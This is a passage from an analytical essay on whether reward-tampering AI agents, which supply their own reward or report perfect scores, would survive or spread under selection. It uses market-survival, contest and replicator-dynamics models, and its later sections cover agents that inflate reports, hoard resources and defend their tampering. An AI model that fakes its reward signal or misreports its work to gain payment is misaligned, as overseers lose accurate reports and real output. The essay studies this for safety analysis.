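If markets are incomplete, an accurate trader may have no way to bet against a mistaken one. Blume and Easley give an example with a single asset, which doubles the money invested in it at every step. One buyer knows this, while another expects the money to triple. They are equally patient, but they don't have logarithmic utility, so how much they save depends on the return they expect. The accurate buyer saves 25% of its wealth at each step and the optimist saves 37.5%. Both earn the same return, so the ratio of the optimist's wealth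 to the accurate buyer's grows by a factor of 1.5 at each step. If they start with equal wealth, the accurate buyer holds only about 2.5% of their combined wealth after nine steps.

The optimist wins here because its mistake makes it save more. If traders could also bet on which return the asset will pay, the accurate buyer could take the optimist's money. Blume and Easley describe a more complicated version in which completing the market in this way makes the optimist vanish. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) also reports Sandroni's point that accurate traders with logarithmic utility have an advantage even in incomplete markets. Their saving doesn't depend on their beliefs, so an optimist can't save more than they do just by being wrong.

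Growth in the total endowment can also favour a mistaken trader. When future goods will be plentiful, a trader whose enjoyment falls off quickly with each extra unit has less reason to save. For a trader with utility *c*<sup>*d*</sup>/*d* from consumption *c*, where *d* is below 1, Blume and Easley's index gains an extra term, *d* times the growth rate. Logarithmic utility corresponds to *d* = 0. Suppose an accurate trader has logarithmic utility, and an equally patient trader who puts the probability at 0.6 has *d* = 0.5. The mistaken trader wins if the total endowment grows by more than about 4.2% per step. So if a model lets the supply of computing power grow, beliefs and patience alone may not determine the outcome.

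A third argument that mistaken traders can prosper concerns risk. *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) studies "noise traders" who misjudge how much returns vary. Those who underestimate the risk hold more of the risky assets, which earn more on average. It concludes that such traders can come to hold a large share of total wealth with a probability close to one, even though they take excessive risks and consume more than rational investors.

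Blume and Easley reject this conclusion. In the model, noise traders don't affect prices, so they are not really trading with the rational investors. If noise traders became dominant in a real market, prices would reflect their mistakes, and traders with accurate beliefs might exploit them. Blume and Easley also argue that survival depends on the average logarithm of the return, so a high expected return doesn't ensure it.

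For example, two traders bet all their money on each toss of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and a correct bet returns twice the stake. The accurate trader puts 60% of its money on heads and 40% on tails, while the overconfident trader puts 90% on heads and 10% on tails. The overconfident trader's expected gain is 16% per toss, compared with 4% for the accurate one. But heads multiplies the overconfident trader's money by 1.8 and tails multiplies it by 0.2, so over many tosses it typically loses about 25% per toss, while the accurate trader typically gains about 2%. In a group of overconfident traders, a few lucky ones keep the average wealth high for a while, but if the group's size is fixed, they too eventually lose nearly all their money.

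The fixed size is important because agents that copy themselves don't form a group of fixed size. Suppose each agent bets on its own coin and turns its winnings into new agents. At every step, some agents' gains then offset others' losses. Once the overconfident population is large enough, it grows by close to 16% per step, while the accurate one grows by 4%. If a single coin decides the outcome for all agents, copying gives no protection and the overconfident population shrinks. De Long and colleagues' argument may therefore apply better to self-copying agents than to traders, as long as the agents' risks are independent. A power cut that affects every agent in a data centre would be a shared risk.

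### How long selection takes

The survival index identifies who wins eventually, but that may take too long to be of interest. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, finds that if investors have identical preferences, those with wrong beliefs can't survive in the limit. With realistic values in his model, though, the process is "excessively slow". He also finds that slight differences in preferences can let an irrational investor dominate the market, even if that investor's beliefs stay substantially wrong.

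The two-event market shows why selection is slow. Suppose that an accurate trader and a mistaken one are equally patient and start with equal wealth. The table gives the time for the mistaken trader's share to fall from 50% to 1% at the average rate, although luck can change this considerably:

| Probability given to A (truth 0.5) | Steps needed | At one step per day | At one step per second |
|---|---|---|---|
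| 0.6 | 225 | 7 months | 4 minutes |
| 0.51 | 23,000 | 63 years | 6 hours |
| 0.501 | 2.3 million | 6,300 years | 27 days |

Selection takes about a hundred times longer to act against an error that is ten times smaller. Selection too slow to matter for a person's investments could be quick among programs that interact every second.

Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, derive this pattern for traders who learn. A trader's error, ε, is the gap between the true probabilities and the closest ones the trader considers. Against an accurate rival, the expected time before the mistaken trader holds less than half the wealth is at most on the order of 1/ε<sup>2</sup>. It can be longer if the rival is still learning, and the bound rises to the order of 1/ε<sup>4</sup> when the rival belongs to one class of slow learners. A deluded agent may therefore last a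 long time among rivals that learn slowly.

Their results also show that world-directed agents can lose to rivals that also aim at the truth but learn more reliably. They measure a learner's *regret*, which is how much less its log wealth has grown than it would have under the best fixed allocation in hindsight. A learner whose regret grows slowly will still vanish if a rival's regret stays constant. Even a learner that considers the correct hypothesis can fail if it randomly gives new evidence slightly too much or too little weight, because it never settles on an answer, even when the errors average out to zero.

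When the world changes, a trader that has become nearly certain of the old probabilities needs a lot of new evidence to change its mind, and loses wealth in the meantime. Easley and colleagues reduce the problem by having the trader keep a small, slowly shrinking weight on every hypothesis it has discarded. They make all their traders in effect equally patient, so they do not test whether patience could compensate for such mistakes.

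*An Evolutionary Analysis of Narrative Selection* (2025) examines another way of learning, in which agents consider their peers' beliefs when they interpret new information. These conformists are the most likely to survive, since selection also removes inaccurate agents from the group they follow. Types that tend towards extreme beliefs do better than milder types when there is little uncertainty, but worse when there is more. Confident delusions may therefore do the least harm in a predictable world, where a blinded agent's plans also last longest.

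### False belief and self-supplied reward

Every trader in these models wants real consumption, whatever it believes. A tampering learner can instead have true beliefs about the world and care only about its signal. The guarding type knows that the coin is fair and that it has faked its own reward, so its relative entropy can be 0. With a discount factor of 0.98, it would score −0.020, higher than either trader in the first example.

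It would be wrong to conclude that the guarding agent must win. A patient trader saves because greater wealth will let it consume more later. The guarding agent already receives the maximum reward and will receive the same tomorrow, however rich it is, as long as its box keeps running. It saves only if more resources make the box safer. The index fits the various agents to different degrees:

| Agent | Beliefs about the world | What it wants | What the index captures |
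|---|---|---|---|
| Noise trader | False | Real consumption | Both its errors and its patience |
| World-directed agent with a poor model | False | Effects in the world | Its errors, but not how much it reinvests |
| Blinded agent | Increasingly out of date | Its faked signal | Its errors, while it still manages resources |
| Guarding agent | Can be accurate | Its faked reward | No penalty for errors, and misleading about saving |
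| Passive agent | True or false | Its faked signal | Nothing, because it invests nothing |

A blinded agent's relative entropy has to be recalculated as the world changes. Suppose an agent correctly believes that A has a 60% chance, then blinds itself, and the chance later falls to 40%. Its penalty rises from 0 to 0.081, more than even perfect patience could offset against an accurate rival with a discount factor of 0.95. The index also applies to agents that misjudge their situation without using a box, such as the simulated prisoner's-dilemma players in *Evolving useful delusions*, provided they have to stake resources on their beliefs.

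The market also pays by result, because a security on A pays only if A really happens. If an agent could tamper with the record of which event occurred, it could collect on a losing bet, and its false beliefs would cost it nothing. The index therefore does not cover payment by report.

### What replaces saving when agents do not trade

False beliefs can also penalize agents that never trade. The price cancels out of the comparison between two traders, so the same formula covers non-traders that must commit resources before they know what will happen. For example, an agent might divide its spending between equipment that works only in event A and equipment that works only in event B. If its return is proportional to what it spent on the right kind, it falls behind an accurate rival exactly as the mistaken trader does. An agent that can wait to see what happens avoids this penalty.

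Saving is harder to translate. In the market, a trader's discount factor sets the share of wealth that it saves. Outside the market, the nearest equivalent is the share of its resources that an agent puts into growth, such as more hardware or more copies. A world-directed agent's spending on its projects then counts as consumption, and so does what a self-deluding agent spends on running its box. A modeller can replace the survival index with

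ln(share reinvested) + average ln(return on what is reinvested).

Suppose a world-directed agent reinvests 95% of its resources and gets back 1.10 units for each unit invested. A guarding agent does less useful work, so it gets back only 1.07, but its box uses few resources and it reinvests 98%. The world-directed agent scores 0.044 and the guarding agent 0.047, so the guarding agent grows faster. If the guarding agent stopped expanding once its box was safe enough, it would lose. The modeller has to set the reinvested share directly, because a discount factor no longer determines it.

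How an agent handles its reserves also affects its survival. According to Blume and Easley, Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed in 1999 that firms which maximise the expected value of payments to their owners eventually fail, because they cap the earnings they keep and a run of losses at some point bankrupts them. A world-directed agent that spends everything above a fixed reserve on its projects would run the same risk. A guarding agent that hoards without limit could have a better chance of lasting indefinitely, even if it never makes a copy.

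Selection on this measure follows replicator dynamics, the rule that a type's share of the population grows in proportion to its fitness relative to the average. Blume and Easley are sceptical of economists who apply this rule to traders imitating one another, and suspect that they often choose it because game theorists have traditionally used it. Their objection is weaker for programs that turn resources into copies, since the number of copies does grow with each type's returns. But a fixed return for each type would still leave out how the types affect one another. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) presents a replicator model in which the persistence of less rational traders depends on the difference in the frictions that each type faces and on whether interaction with the other type helps or harms them.

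## Adding conflict, bluffing and predation between agents

In the market and copying models, agents compete only by earning or saving more than their rivals. If agents can also seize each other's resources, an agent's fitness depends on whether it can keep what it has. This puts most self-deluding agents at a disadvantage, although a distorted view of the world sometimes helps in a fight.

### Theft and deterrence

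An allowance keeps a passive agent running, but it also makes the agent worth robbing. With the earlier figures, a passive agent on an allowance of 6 units spends 2 on staying in operation and 0.25 on its box, so it saves 3.75 units per step. After 20 steps it holds 75 units and does nothing to protect them. A world-directed agent that works full-time on the same allowance saves 1 unit per step. If a raid uses 5 units, robbing the passive agent gains it 70 units, as much as it would save in 70 steps of work.

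A blinded agent can set up defences before it enters its box, but it can't see whether they still work. Rivals deliberately look for weaknesses, so its defences are likely to fail sooner than plans that only have to survive chance events. If each attempt has a 10% chance of finding a way in, the defences have about a 12% chance of lasting through 20 attempts.

A guarding agent can see an attack coming and respond. Suppose it also holds 75 units, and a raid uses up 5 of the raider's own units and has an even chance of taking all 75. The raider expects a net gain of 32.5 units, so it attacks. To deter it, the guarding agent must make a raid use up more than 37.5 units or cut the raider's chance of success below about 7%. Spending its savings on defence makes a raid harder and leaves less to steal.

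The guarding agent may also fight when a world-directed agent would give up. A world-directed agent has little reason to use 100 units to defend 75, unless this discourages later raids. But the guarding agent, like the survival agent it can be equivalent to, has a strong reason to fight if losing would end all its future reward. This also makes it vulnerable to threats. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of 1 per step, its discounted future reward totals 100, so a 5% chance of deletion lowers that total by 5 in expectation. It has no other use for its surplus, so it should hand the surplus over if this removes the threat, unless doing so would leave it too weak to resist the next one.

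Strong defences can benefit a whole population by deterring attacks. In the Hawk–Dove game, a standard model of animal fights, Hawks fight until they win or are injured, while Doves only display and retreat if attacked. Suppose the prize is worth 4, an injury reduces the payoff by 10, and two Doves get 2 each on average. The population settles at 40% Hawks, with an average payoff of 1.2. If an injury reduces the payoff by 20 instead, only 20% are Hawks and the average rises to 1.6. *Rapid environmental change in games* (2019) reports the same effect: more harmful conflict raises everyone's expected payoff once behaviour has adjusted to it. Passive agents don't share in this benefit because attacking them remains safe, so raiders deterred elsewhere would have more reason to look for them.

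### When overconfidence wins contests

*The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009) describes a contest in which a false belief can raise fitness. Two agents want a resource worth *r*. If only one claims it, that agent gets it at no loss. If both claim it, each loses *c* in fitness and the stronger one gets the resource. An agent claims the resource only if it thinks it is stronger than its rival.

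Each agent is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate its rival's strength, always by a fixed amount, ε. It may also misjudge its own strength by *k*, which is positive for an overconfident agent and 0 for an unbiased one.

For example, suppose that *r* is 10, *c* is 4 and ε is 2. An agent of strength 6 meets an unbiased rival of strength 5. If the agent is also unbiased, it sees the rival as either 7 or 3, so it claims half the time. The rival sees the agent as either 8 or 4 and also claims half the time. The agent therefore has a 25% chance of winning a fight, which gains it 6, and a 25% chance of taking the resource unopposed, which gains it 10. Its expected payoff is 4. If the agent instead overrates itself by 2, it thinks its strength is 8 and always claims. Its expected payoff rises to 8 because it no longer walks away from contests it would win.

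Overconfidence can also lead an agent into fights it will lose:

| Agent's true advantage | Payoff if unbiased | Payoff if overconfident by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | 10 | 10 |
| +1 | 4 | 8 |
| −1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| −3 | 0 | −2 |

If these four contests are equally common, overconfidence is an advantage when the ratio of the prize to the cost of fighting is above 3/2. Johnson and Fowler derive the same threshold for a whole population. Above it, the only stable population is one in which every agent overrates itself by exactly ε. Between 1/3 and 3/2, a mixture of overconfident and underconfident agents is stable, and an unbiased population can also be stable if ε is small. Below 1/3, underconfident agents can take over.

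When Johnson and Fowler drew the size of the errors from a normal distribution, overconfidence won above a ratio of about 0.7 and underconfidence won below it. Unbiased agents were stable only at the exact point where the two biases balanced. If fighting harmed winners only a fifth as much as losers, the threshold for overconfidence fell to 0.45. Greater uncertainty about rivals favoured a stronger bias in either direction.

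Confidence helps only up to a point. Johnson and Fowler treat Hawks as infinitely overconfident and Doves as infinitely underconfident, and find that moderately overconfident agents beat both. Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011) simulated war between states in *Fortune Favours the Bold*, and also found that overconfident states usually prevailed, but that moderately overconfident ones did best.

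The unbiased agent in the contest model judges its own strength correctly but ignores the prize and the cost when it decides, so these results don't show that accurate agents lose. Against a rival that is sure to fight, a prize of 10 and a cost of 4 justify a claim whenever the chance of winning exceeds 40%. An accurate agent that made this calculation would claim more often, without any false belief. *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (2020) supports this objection, because it finds that unequal costs of error make choices bolder whether or not beliefs are distorted. Johnson and Fowler acknowledge that their biased agents behave as if they were calculating the risk, and suggest that bias may be a way to reach the same decision with less computation. A world-directed agent that can do the calculation doesn't need the bias.

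A delusion box is also a poor source of this kind of confidence. It helps only if it distorts the agent's view of its own strength and the agent still wants the prize. If the box already supplies the maximum reward, the agent has no reason to claim anything that doesn't protect the box.

### Bluffing without self-deception

Rivals in Johnson and Fowler's model can't see how confident an agent is, so overconfidence doesn't help by frightening them. *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game* (Li, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2016) adds bluffing. Each agent has a fixed real strength, a belief about that strength, and a displayed strength that rivals see. Overconfidence and bluffing can both change as agents imitate successful neighbours.

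Suppose an agent of strength 5 displays a strength of 9, and an honest rival of strength 8 stays out of the contest. Under the model's rules, the bluffer then claims the prize only if it believes it is stronger than 8. Bluffing therefore drives rivals away, and overconfidence leads the bluffer to claim the prize. In runs without punishment, agents that bluffed little disappeared first, and those with low confidence disappeared later.

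In other runs, agents exposed as bluffers in a fight could lose their reputation, and their bluffing and overconfidence both fell to the lowest levels in the population. Overconfidence almost disappeared when fights were frequent and exposed bluffers were always punished. Bluffing was harder to remove, especially where agents had many neighbours. It also generally evolved to a higher level than overconfidence, which Li and colleagues attribute to the immediate benefit of bluffing.

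Outside this model, bluffing doesn't need self-deception, because an agent that weighed its options could claim the abandoned prize without being overconfident. A world-directed agent can exaggerate its strength as easily as a guarding agent can. A passive agent can't compete, but it might last longer if its machines still look defended.

### Preferences that change how rivals behave

A distorted goal can also help an agent by changing what its rivals do. *What to Maximize If You Must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2002) models agents whose perceived payoff equals their real payoff plus a distortion, such as spite or an inflated view of their own returns. The agents choose actions based on their perceived payoff, and selection makes those with higher real payoffs more common.

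A distortion affects an agent's real payoff directly, by changing its own behaviour, and indirectly, by changing its rivals' behaviour. An undistorted agent already plays the best response to its rivals, so a very small change in its own behaviour barely lowers its real payoff, just as a small step from the top of a smooth hill barely changes one's height. The effect of the change in its rivals' behaviour need not be negligible. Heifetz and colleagues prove that, as a result, in almost every game with smoothly adjustable actions and for almost every type of distortion, some amount of distortion raises the agent's real payoff, so selection will not produce a population made up entirely of agents that maximise their real payoff.

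The proof assumes that agents reach an equilibrium given each other's actual preferences, as they would if they could see those preferences. It doesn't show that every distortion helps. For example, if a little altruism helps in a game, a little spite usually hurts.

One of their examples can represent two agents that draw on a shared pool of resources. If one agent's level of activity is *x* and its rival's is *y*, its real payoff is

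(28 − 0.8*y* − *x*)*x*,

with numbers chosen here for illustration. An agent with a bias of 4 believes that each unit of activity brings it 4 more than it really does. The payoffs are:

| Case | Agent's real payoff | Rival's real payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither is biased | 100 | 100 |
| Agent has a bias of 4, and the rival knows | 103.8 | 81.9 |
| Agent has a bias of 4, and the rival doesn't know | 96 | 84 |
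| Agent is passive, and the rival knows | 0 | 196 |

The biased agent raises its activity from 10 to about 12.4. A rival that expects this cuts its own activity to about 9, and the agent gains more from that cut than it loses by its mistake. If the rival doesn't know about the bias, it stays at 10 and the bias leaves the agent worse off.

A bias above about 7.9 lowers the agent's payoff even if the rival sees it. If both agents can be biased, selection leads to a bias of about 3.6 in each, which leaves the whole population worse off, with each agent getting about 87 instead of 100.

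Whether a hidden bias is an advantage also depends on population size. In a large population where most agents average 100, a biased agent is at a disadvantage because it gets only 96. But if it and its rival were the only competitors, the biased agent would gain ground because its 96 beats the rival's 84. A modeller who simulates only a few agents could mistake this effect for an advantage that would persist in a large population.

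### Whether rivals can see the distortion

The advantage shrinks as rivals become less able to see an agent's preferences. In the same example, Heifetz and colleagues' formula gives a long-run bias of 3.6 if agents always see each other's preferences, 1.9 if they see them in half of their encounters, 0.4 if they see them in a tenth, and zero if they never see them.

An agent might try to display a bias it doesn't have. If faking carried no penalty, rivals would learn to ignore the display. Heifetz and colleagues therefore add a penalty that rises with the square of the gap between the real bias and the displayed one. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the example gives a real bias of 2.9 and a displayed bias of 3.7. Agents exaggerate their bias, but the penalty keeps the display partly truthful.

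Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) study how agents' ability to observe each other's preferences affects stability in games with a limited set of actions. If agents can't observe these preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the real payoffs, which means that no agent could do better by changing only its own action. If agents can observe them, even some strict Nash equilibria, where any such change would make the agent worse off, can become unstable.

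Suppose two agents get 4 each if both choose project A, 2 each if both choose project B, and nothing if they choose differently. A population that always chooses B is stuck, because an agent that switches to A alone gets nothing. But newcomers that can recognise one another could choose A together and B with everyone else. They would do slightly better than the others even if they recognised each other in only 1% of their meetings.

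The signal's quality therefore matters more than its frequency. According to *A note on evolution of preferences*, every strict Nash equilibrium remains stable if the signal about an opponent's preferences is almost uninformative, however often it arrives. In the example, A is the better choice only if the other agent has more than a one-third chance of choosing it too, and rare newcomers can't infer that from an almost uninformative signal.

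Newcomers can also imitate a visible type. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* describes mutants that treat members of the existing population as those members treat each other, but cooperate efficiently among themselves. Among guarding agents that fight everyone who approaches, such newcomers could fight the guards but spare one another, and so lose less to conflict. They would need to recognise their own kind and run two sets of behaviour, and the disadvantage of this extra complexity could cancel the benefit.

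Agents that can choose whom to deal with may avoid a rival type they recognise. Wang and Wu (2025), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, find that evolution then favours agents that prefer partners like themselves and cooperate efficiently with them. World-directed agents that could recognise a self-deluding agent might exclude it from joint projects, even if it was too well defended to rob.

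### When a delusion box gives an advantage

A selection model should therefore specify how likely rivals are to recognise a self-deluding agent before they act. Recognition affects the types differently:

| Type | If rivals recognise it | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | They can rob it at little risk | It may be safe while it looks defended |
| Blinded | They may yield if its plan is to fight, or rob it where it can't respond | Its plan to fight deters nobody |
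| Guarding | They may avoid its box but extort its surplus | They treat it like any other rival |

Blindness has one advantage in a conflict, because an agent that can't receive a threat can't give in to it. Suppose a blinded agent's plan is to claim every contested resource. A rival that knows this and has an even chance of winning a prize worth 10 should yield if the harm from fighting would exceed 5. Heifetz and colleagues trace the idea that such a commitment can be valuable back to the economist Thomas Schelling. The commitment fails if the rival is much stronger or doesn't know about the plan. Two blinded agents with the same plan would fight over every contested resource.

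The guarding agent gains if rivals know that it will give up almost anything to defend its box. It gains less if they also know how little it values its surplus. Either type of agent gets this advantage only if it can still act in the contest and its rivals recognise its commitment and back down. A passive agent can't act in the contest, and rivals respond by taking more, as in the shared-pool example, where the passive agent gets nothing and its rival gets 196.

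Heifetz and colleagues' theorem is weak evidence that delusion boxes will survive selection, because it shows that some degree of distortion is beneficial, while a box that fixes the reward at its maximum is an extreme distortion. An agent that received only a small part of its reward from a box would be closer to the cases the theorem covers.

### Predators and prey with inherited rewards

These models fix how agents behave or assume that they reach an equilibrium. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya (2025) instead extend their food-and-movement simulation to prey and predators that have to learn what to do. Prey eat food, and predators eat prey by touching them with their mouths, which gives them 60% of the prey's energy. The simulation allows up to 450 prey and 50 predators at a time. An agent's reward at each step is

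*r* = *w*<sub>eat</sub> × *n* + 0.01 × *w*<sub>act</sub> × *m* + 0.1 × *w*<sub>prey</sub> × *s*<sub>prey</sub> + 0.1 × *w*<sub>pred</sub> × *s*<sub>pred</sub>.

Here *n* is the number of items eaten, *m* is the strength of movement as a share of the maximum, and the two *s* terms measure how close the nearest visible prey and predator are, from 0 (none in range) to 1 (touching). As in the earlier simulation, children inherit the weights but no skills. A prey agent with a negative *w*<sub>pred</sub> finds the sight of a predator unpleasant, which Kanagawa and Doya treat as fear.

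Five runs of the standard setting lasted 10.24 million steps each, or about 470 to 500 generations of prey. Fear was dominant among prey in three runs. In the other two, most prey evolved a positive reward for seeing predators, although every run contained some prey of both kinds.

Kanagawa and Doya suggest that prey became attracted to predators because living in groups replaced individual escape. In the two runs where this happened, prey also evolved a strong reward for seeing other prey. One of the fearful runs gives the explanation some support. After about 5 million steps, its prey split into two lineages. One formed larger groups and mostly had a positive reward for predators, while the other was more solitary and turned away from predators more strongly. They coexisted for millions of steps before the fearful lineage became more numerous, between 8 and 9 million steps.

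Attraction to predators may not be useful in itself. Group living may have protected the prey so well that selection on their reaction to predators became weak. Mutations were large enough for a weight to drift by more than 10 over a run without any selection, so the weight on predators could then have become positive by chance. The attraction is an apparently harmful reward that persists because of what other agents do, although, like the earlier taste for movement, it isn't reward tampering.

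More dangerous predators produced stronger fear. When Kanagawa and Doya gave predators larger mouths, prey evolved a more negative reward for seeing them and a more positive one for seeing each other. In one run, the large-mouthed predators died out after about 2 million steps, following a sudden fall in the number of prey. Agents that live by robbing others could destroy their own source of income in the same way.

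As the food supply rose from 0.4 to 0.6 items per step, the average number of predators rose from about 18 to 25, while the average number of prey fell from about 375 to 342. These averages leave out the runs in which a species died out, including 8 of the 13 runs with the most food. If extra food had the same effect in a population with delusion boxes, a larger allowance for passive agents could mainly feed the agents that rob them.

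In a separate experiment, Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with fixed pitfalls that took 10 units of energy from any agent that touched them. Two of the seven populations died out. In all five that survived, agents evolved a positive reward for seeing pitfalls, probably because uneaten food collected around the pitfalls. Some agents survived three or four collisions. A modeller therefore can't represent hostile rivals just by adding a fixed hazard, because rivals move, multiply when they succeed and become scarce when their victims do.

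## Putting the assumptions together and solving the model

Assumptions about work, payment, copying and conflict can favour different types of agent, so a modeller has to combine them to find out which type spreads. The small model below does this for two types. It is an original illustration, not a published model, and uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

### Income and the threshold for spreading

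Let *c* be the share of pay that follows results. The remaining share, 1 − *c*, follows reports. A world-directed agent's output is 1 by definition, because retained output is measured against it. A report of 1 is a perfect score. Honest work falls short of perfection, so the world-directed agent truthfully reports *q*, which is below 1. The self-deluding agent has a retained output of *e* and reports 1. Their incomes are:

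- self-deluding: *ce* + (1 − *c*)
- world-directed: *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*

Fitness is income multiplied by the share of income that an agent spends on copies. If both types spend the same share, it cancels out of the comparison, and the self-deluding type spreads when its income is higher. Rearranging the two incomes gives the condition

(1 − *c*)(1 − *q*) > *c*(1 − *e*).

The left side is what the self-deluding agent gains by inflating its report, and the right side is what it loses by doing less work. Solving for *c* gives the threshold:

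*c* < (1 − *q*)/((1 − *q*) + (1 − *e*)).

Suppose honest work scores 0.6. An agent with a retained output of 0.2 spreads only if *c* is below 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or 1/3. For a guarding agent with a retained output of 0.9, the threshold is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 0.8. A payer that tied three quarters of its payments to results would therefore stop the first agent from spreading, but not the second. The second case is worth taking seriously because Bengio and colleagues expect a tampering agent to gather power until it can tamper safely.

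When half of pay depends on results, the condition reduces to *e* > *q*, so the self-deluding agent wins if its real output, as a share of the honest agent's, exceeds the honest agent's score.

The threshold is also higher when honest work scores badly. The summary-writing experiment in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* gives rough values of 0.20 for *q* and 0.25 for *e*. With these values, the self-deluding type would spread unless more than about 52% of the payoff depended on results.

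These incomes assume that the tampering affects the score the payer sees. If it didn't, the self-deluding agent would score *eq*, and its income would be *e* times its rival's, whatever *c* is. An agent with a retained output of 0.2 would have to spend five times as large a share of its income on copies to keep up.

### How quickly one type replaces the other

Replicator dynamics turns these fitnesses into a forecast. Let *x* be the self-deluding type's share of the population, and *w*<sub>D</sub> and *w*<sub>W</sub> the fitnesses of the self-deluding and world-directed types. Average fitness is

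*w̄* = *x* *w*<sub>D</sub> + (1 − *x*)*w*<sub>W</sub>,

and the self-deluding type's share in the next generation is

*x*′ = *x* *w*<sub>D</sub>/*w̄*.

A generation here is one round of earning and copying, after which the copies replace their parents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) derives the rule in this form for a population of cooperators and defectors. It also gives a continuous version, which Taylor and Jonker published in 1978 and Zeeman in 1979. The continuous version approximates the rule when shares change little from one generation to the next. Some of the changes below are large, so the generation-by-generation version is safer.

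When *c* is 0.5 and *e* is 0.2, the self-deluding type's fitness is 0.6 and the world-directed type's is 0.8. If the two types start with equal shares, average fitness is 0.7, so the self-deluding share falls to 0.5 × 0.6/0.7, or about 43%, after one generation. Over longer periods, it is easier to track the ratio of self-deluding to world-directed agents, which is multiplied by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, in every generation. After 16 generations the ratio is about 0.01, and the self-deluding share is below 1%.

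The same method gives the time for the losing type to fall from half of the population to below 1% in other cases, all with *q* at 0.6:

| Share paid by result (*c*) | Retained output (*e*) | Self-deluding fitness | World-directed fitness | Losing type | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.00 | Self-deluding | 3 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.00 | Self-deluding | 44 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Self-deluding | 16 |
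| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.80 | World-directed | 27 |
| 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.74 | Self-deluding | 168 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.68 | World-directed | 22 |
| 0 | Any | 1.00 | 0.60 | World-directed | 9 |

In this model, the self-deluding type always dies out when payment depends entirely on results, but a guarding agent lasts almost 15 times as long as one that does little work. Selection is also slow near the threshold, as the row for *c* = 0.35 shows.

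The rule doesn't require agents to reproduce. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (Fontanari, 2024) gives a new proof that the continuous version also describes imitation, once random variation averages out. Its players compare their current payoffs and decide whether to switch strategy. The model can therefore represent developers who copy a competitor's more successful design, provided they judge success by the same income.

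The last row, where pay depends entirely on reports, has an analogue in science. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) simulates scientists for whom publication is a main factor in career success. Poor research methods spread among them even though nobody cheats deliberately. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) adds agents that care about the shared goal as well as the measure that decides who succeeds. They consider both when choosing how much effort to make, which can stop the population from becoming fully devoted to the measure. The two-type model has no such restraint because its agents can't adjust their behaviour, so it may exaggerate how completely one type replaces the other.

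### Unequal copying and dishonest rivals

The types may not spend the same share of their income on copies. Let *k* be the self-deluding type's share divided by the world-directed type's. Running a box lowers *k*, as does losing income to raiders, while a rival that spends heavily on its own projects raises it. The threshold becomes

*c* < (*k* − *q*)/(*k*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *q*)).

If self-deluding agents copy at 0.8 times the rate of world-directed agents (*k* = 0.8), the threshold for *e* = 0.2 drops from 1/3 to 0.2/1.04, or about 0.19. If *k* is below *q*, which is 0.6 here, the self-deluding type can't spread even when pay depends entirely on reports. If world-directed agents instead copy at 0.8 times the self-deluding rate, *k* is 1.25 and the threshold rises to 0.46.

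The model also assumes that world-directed agents report honestly. A world-directed agent that works full-time and falsely reports a perfect score earns 1 for any value of *c*. If both agents copy equally, it beats a self-deluding agent with *e* below 1 whenever any pay follows results. It can still lose if tampering saves effort. For example, when *k* is 1.25 and *e* is 0.2, the self-deluding agent wins if *c* is below 0.25.

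### How the payer divides the money

So far, every agent has received the same fixed mix of the two kinds of pay. A payer could instead pay everyone by result in some generations and everyone by report in others, perhaps because it audits only occasionally. If it pays by result in a proportion *c* of generations, the average income is the same as before, but the outcome can differ.

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, explain why. In their model, copies of an agent choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. Each generation, the environment rewards one of these actions, and only copies that chose it reproduce. Suppose it rewards the task in 80% of generations. A single copy has the best chance of success if it always does the task, but if every copy does so, the population dies out the first time the environment rewards following the rule. Long-run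 growth is highest when 80% of copies do the task and 20% follow the rule. Brennan and colleagues measure the penalty for any other split by relative entropy, the same quantity by which false beliefs lower the market index.

Shared changes in payment have a similar effect here, because growth multiplies from one generation to the next. A self-deluding agent's fitness is *e* in a generation with payment by result and 1 in a generation with payment by report. Its rival's is 1 and *q*. Comparing average logarithms gives a new threshold:

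*c* < ln *q*/(ln *q* + ln *e*).

For *e* = 0.2, the threshold is about 0.24 instead of 1/3, because the type takes a long time to recover from a generation in which it shrinks to a fifth of its size. For *e* = 0.9, the threshold rises slightly, from 0.80 to 0.83. The difference is greatest for a passive agent, with *e* = 0. Under the fixed mix, this type spreads if *c* is below 0.29. Under the alternating scheme, it vanishes in the first generation with payment by result, which arrives after 1/*c* generations on average. If the payer chose the kind of payment separately for each agent, agents would no longer share the risk, and the original thresholds would return.

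A payer might also set fixed budgets, dividing a quarter of its money in proportion to output (the result budget) and the rest in proportion to reported scores (the report budget). An agent's earnings then depend on how many others share each budget. As the number of self-deluding agents grows, more perfect scores share the report budget, while the remaining world-directed agents face less competition for the result budget. With *e* at 0.2 and *q* at 0.6, the population settles at 56% self-deluding. The two types coexist whenever the result budget is between about 9% and 45% of the total.

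The two types of agent also coexist if the payer reacts to tampering, as in the auditing example. If the payer always sets *c* equal to the current share of self-deluding agents, that share settles at 1/3 when *e* is 0.2 and at 80% when *e* is 0.9.

### Rediscovery of the box

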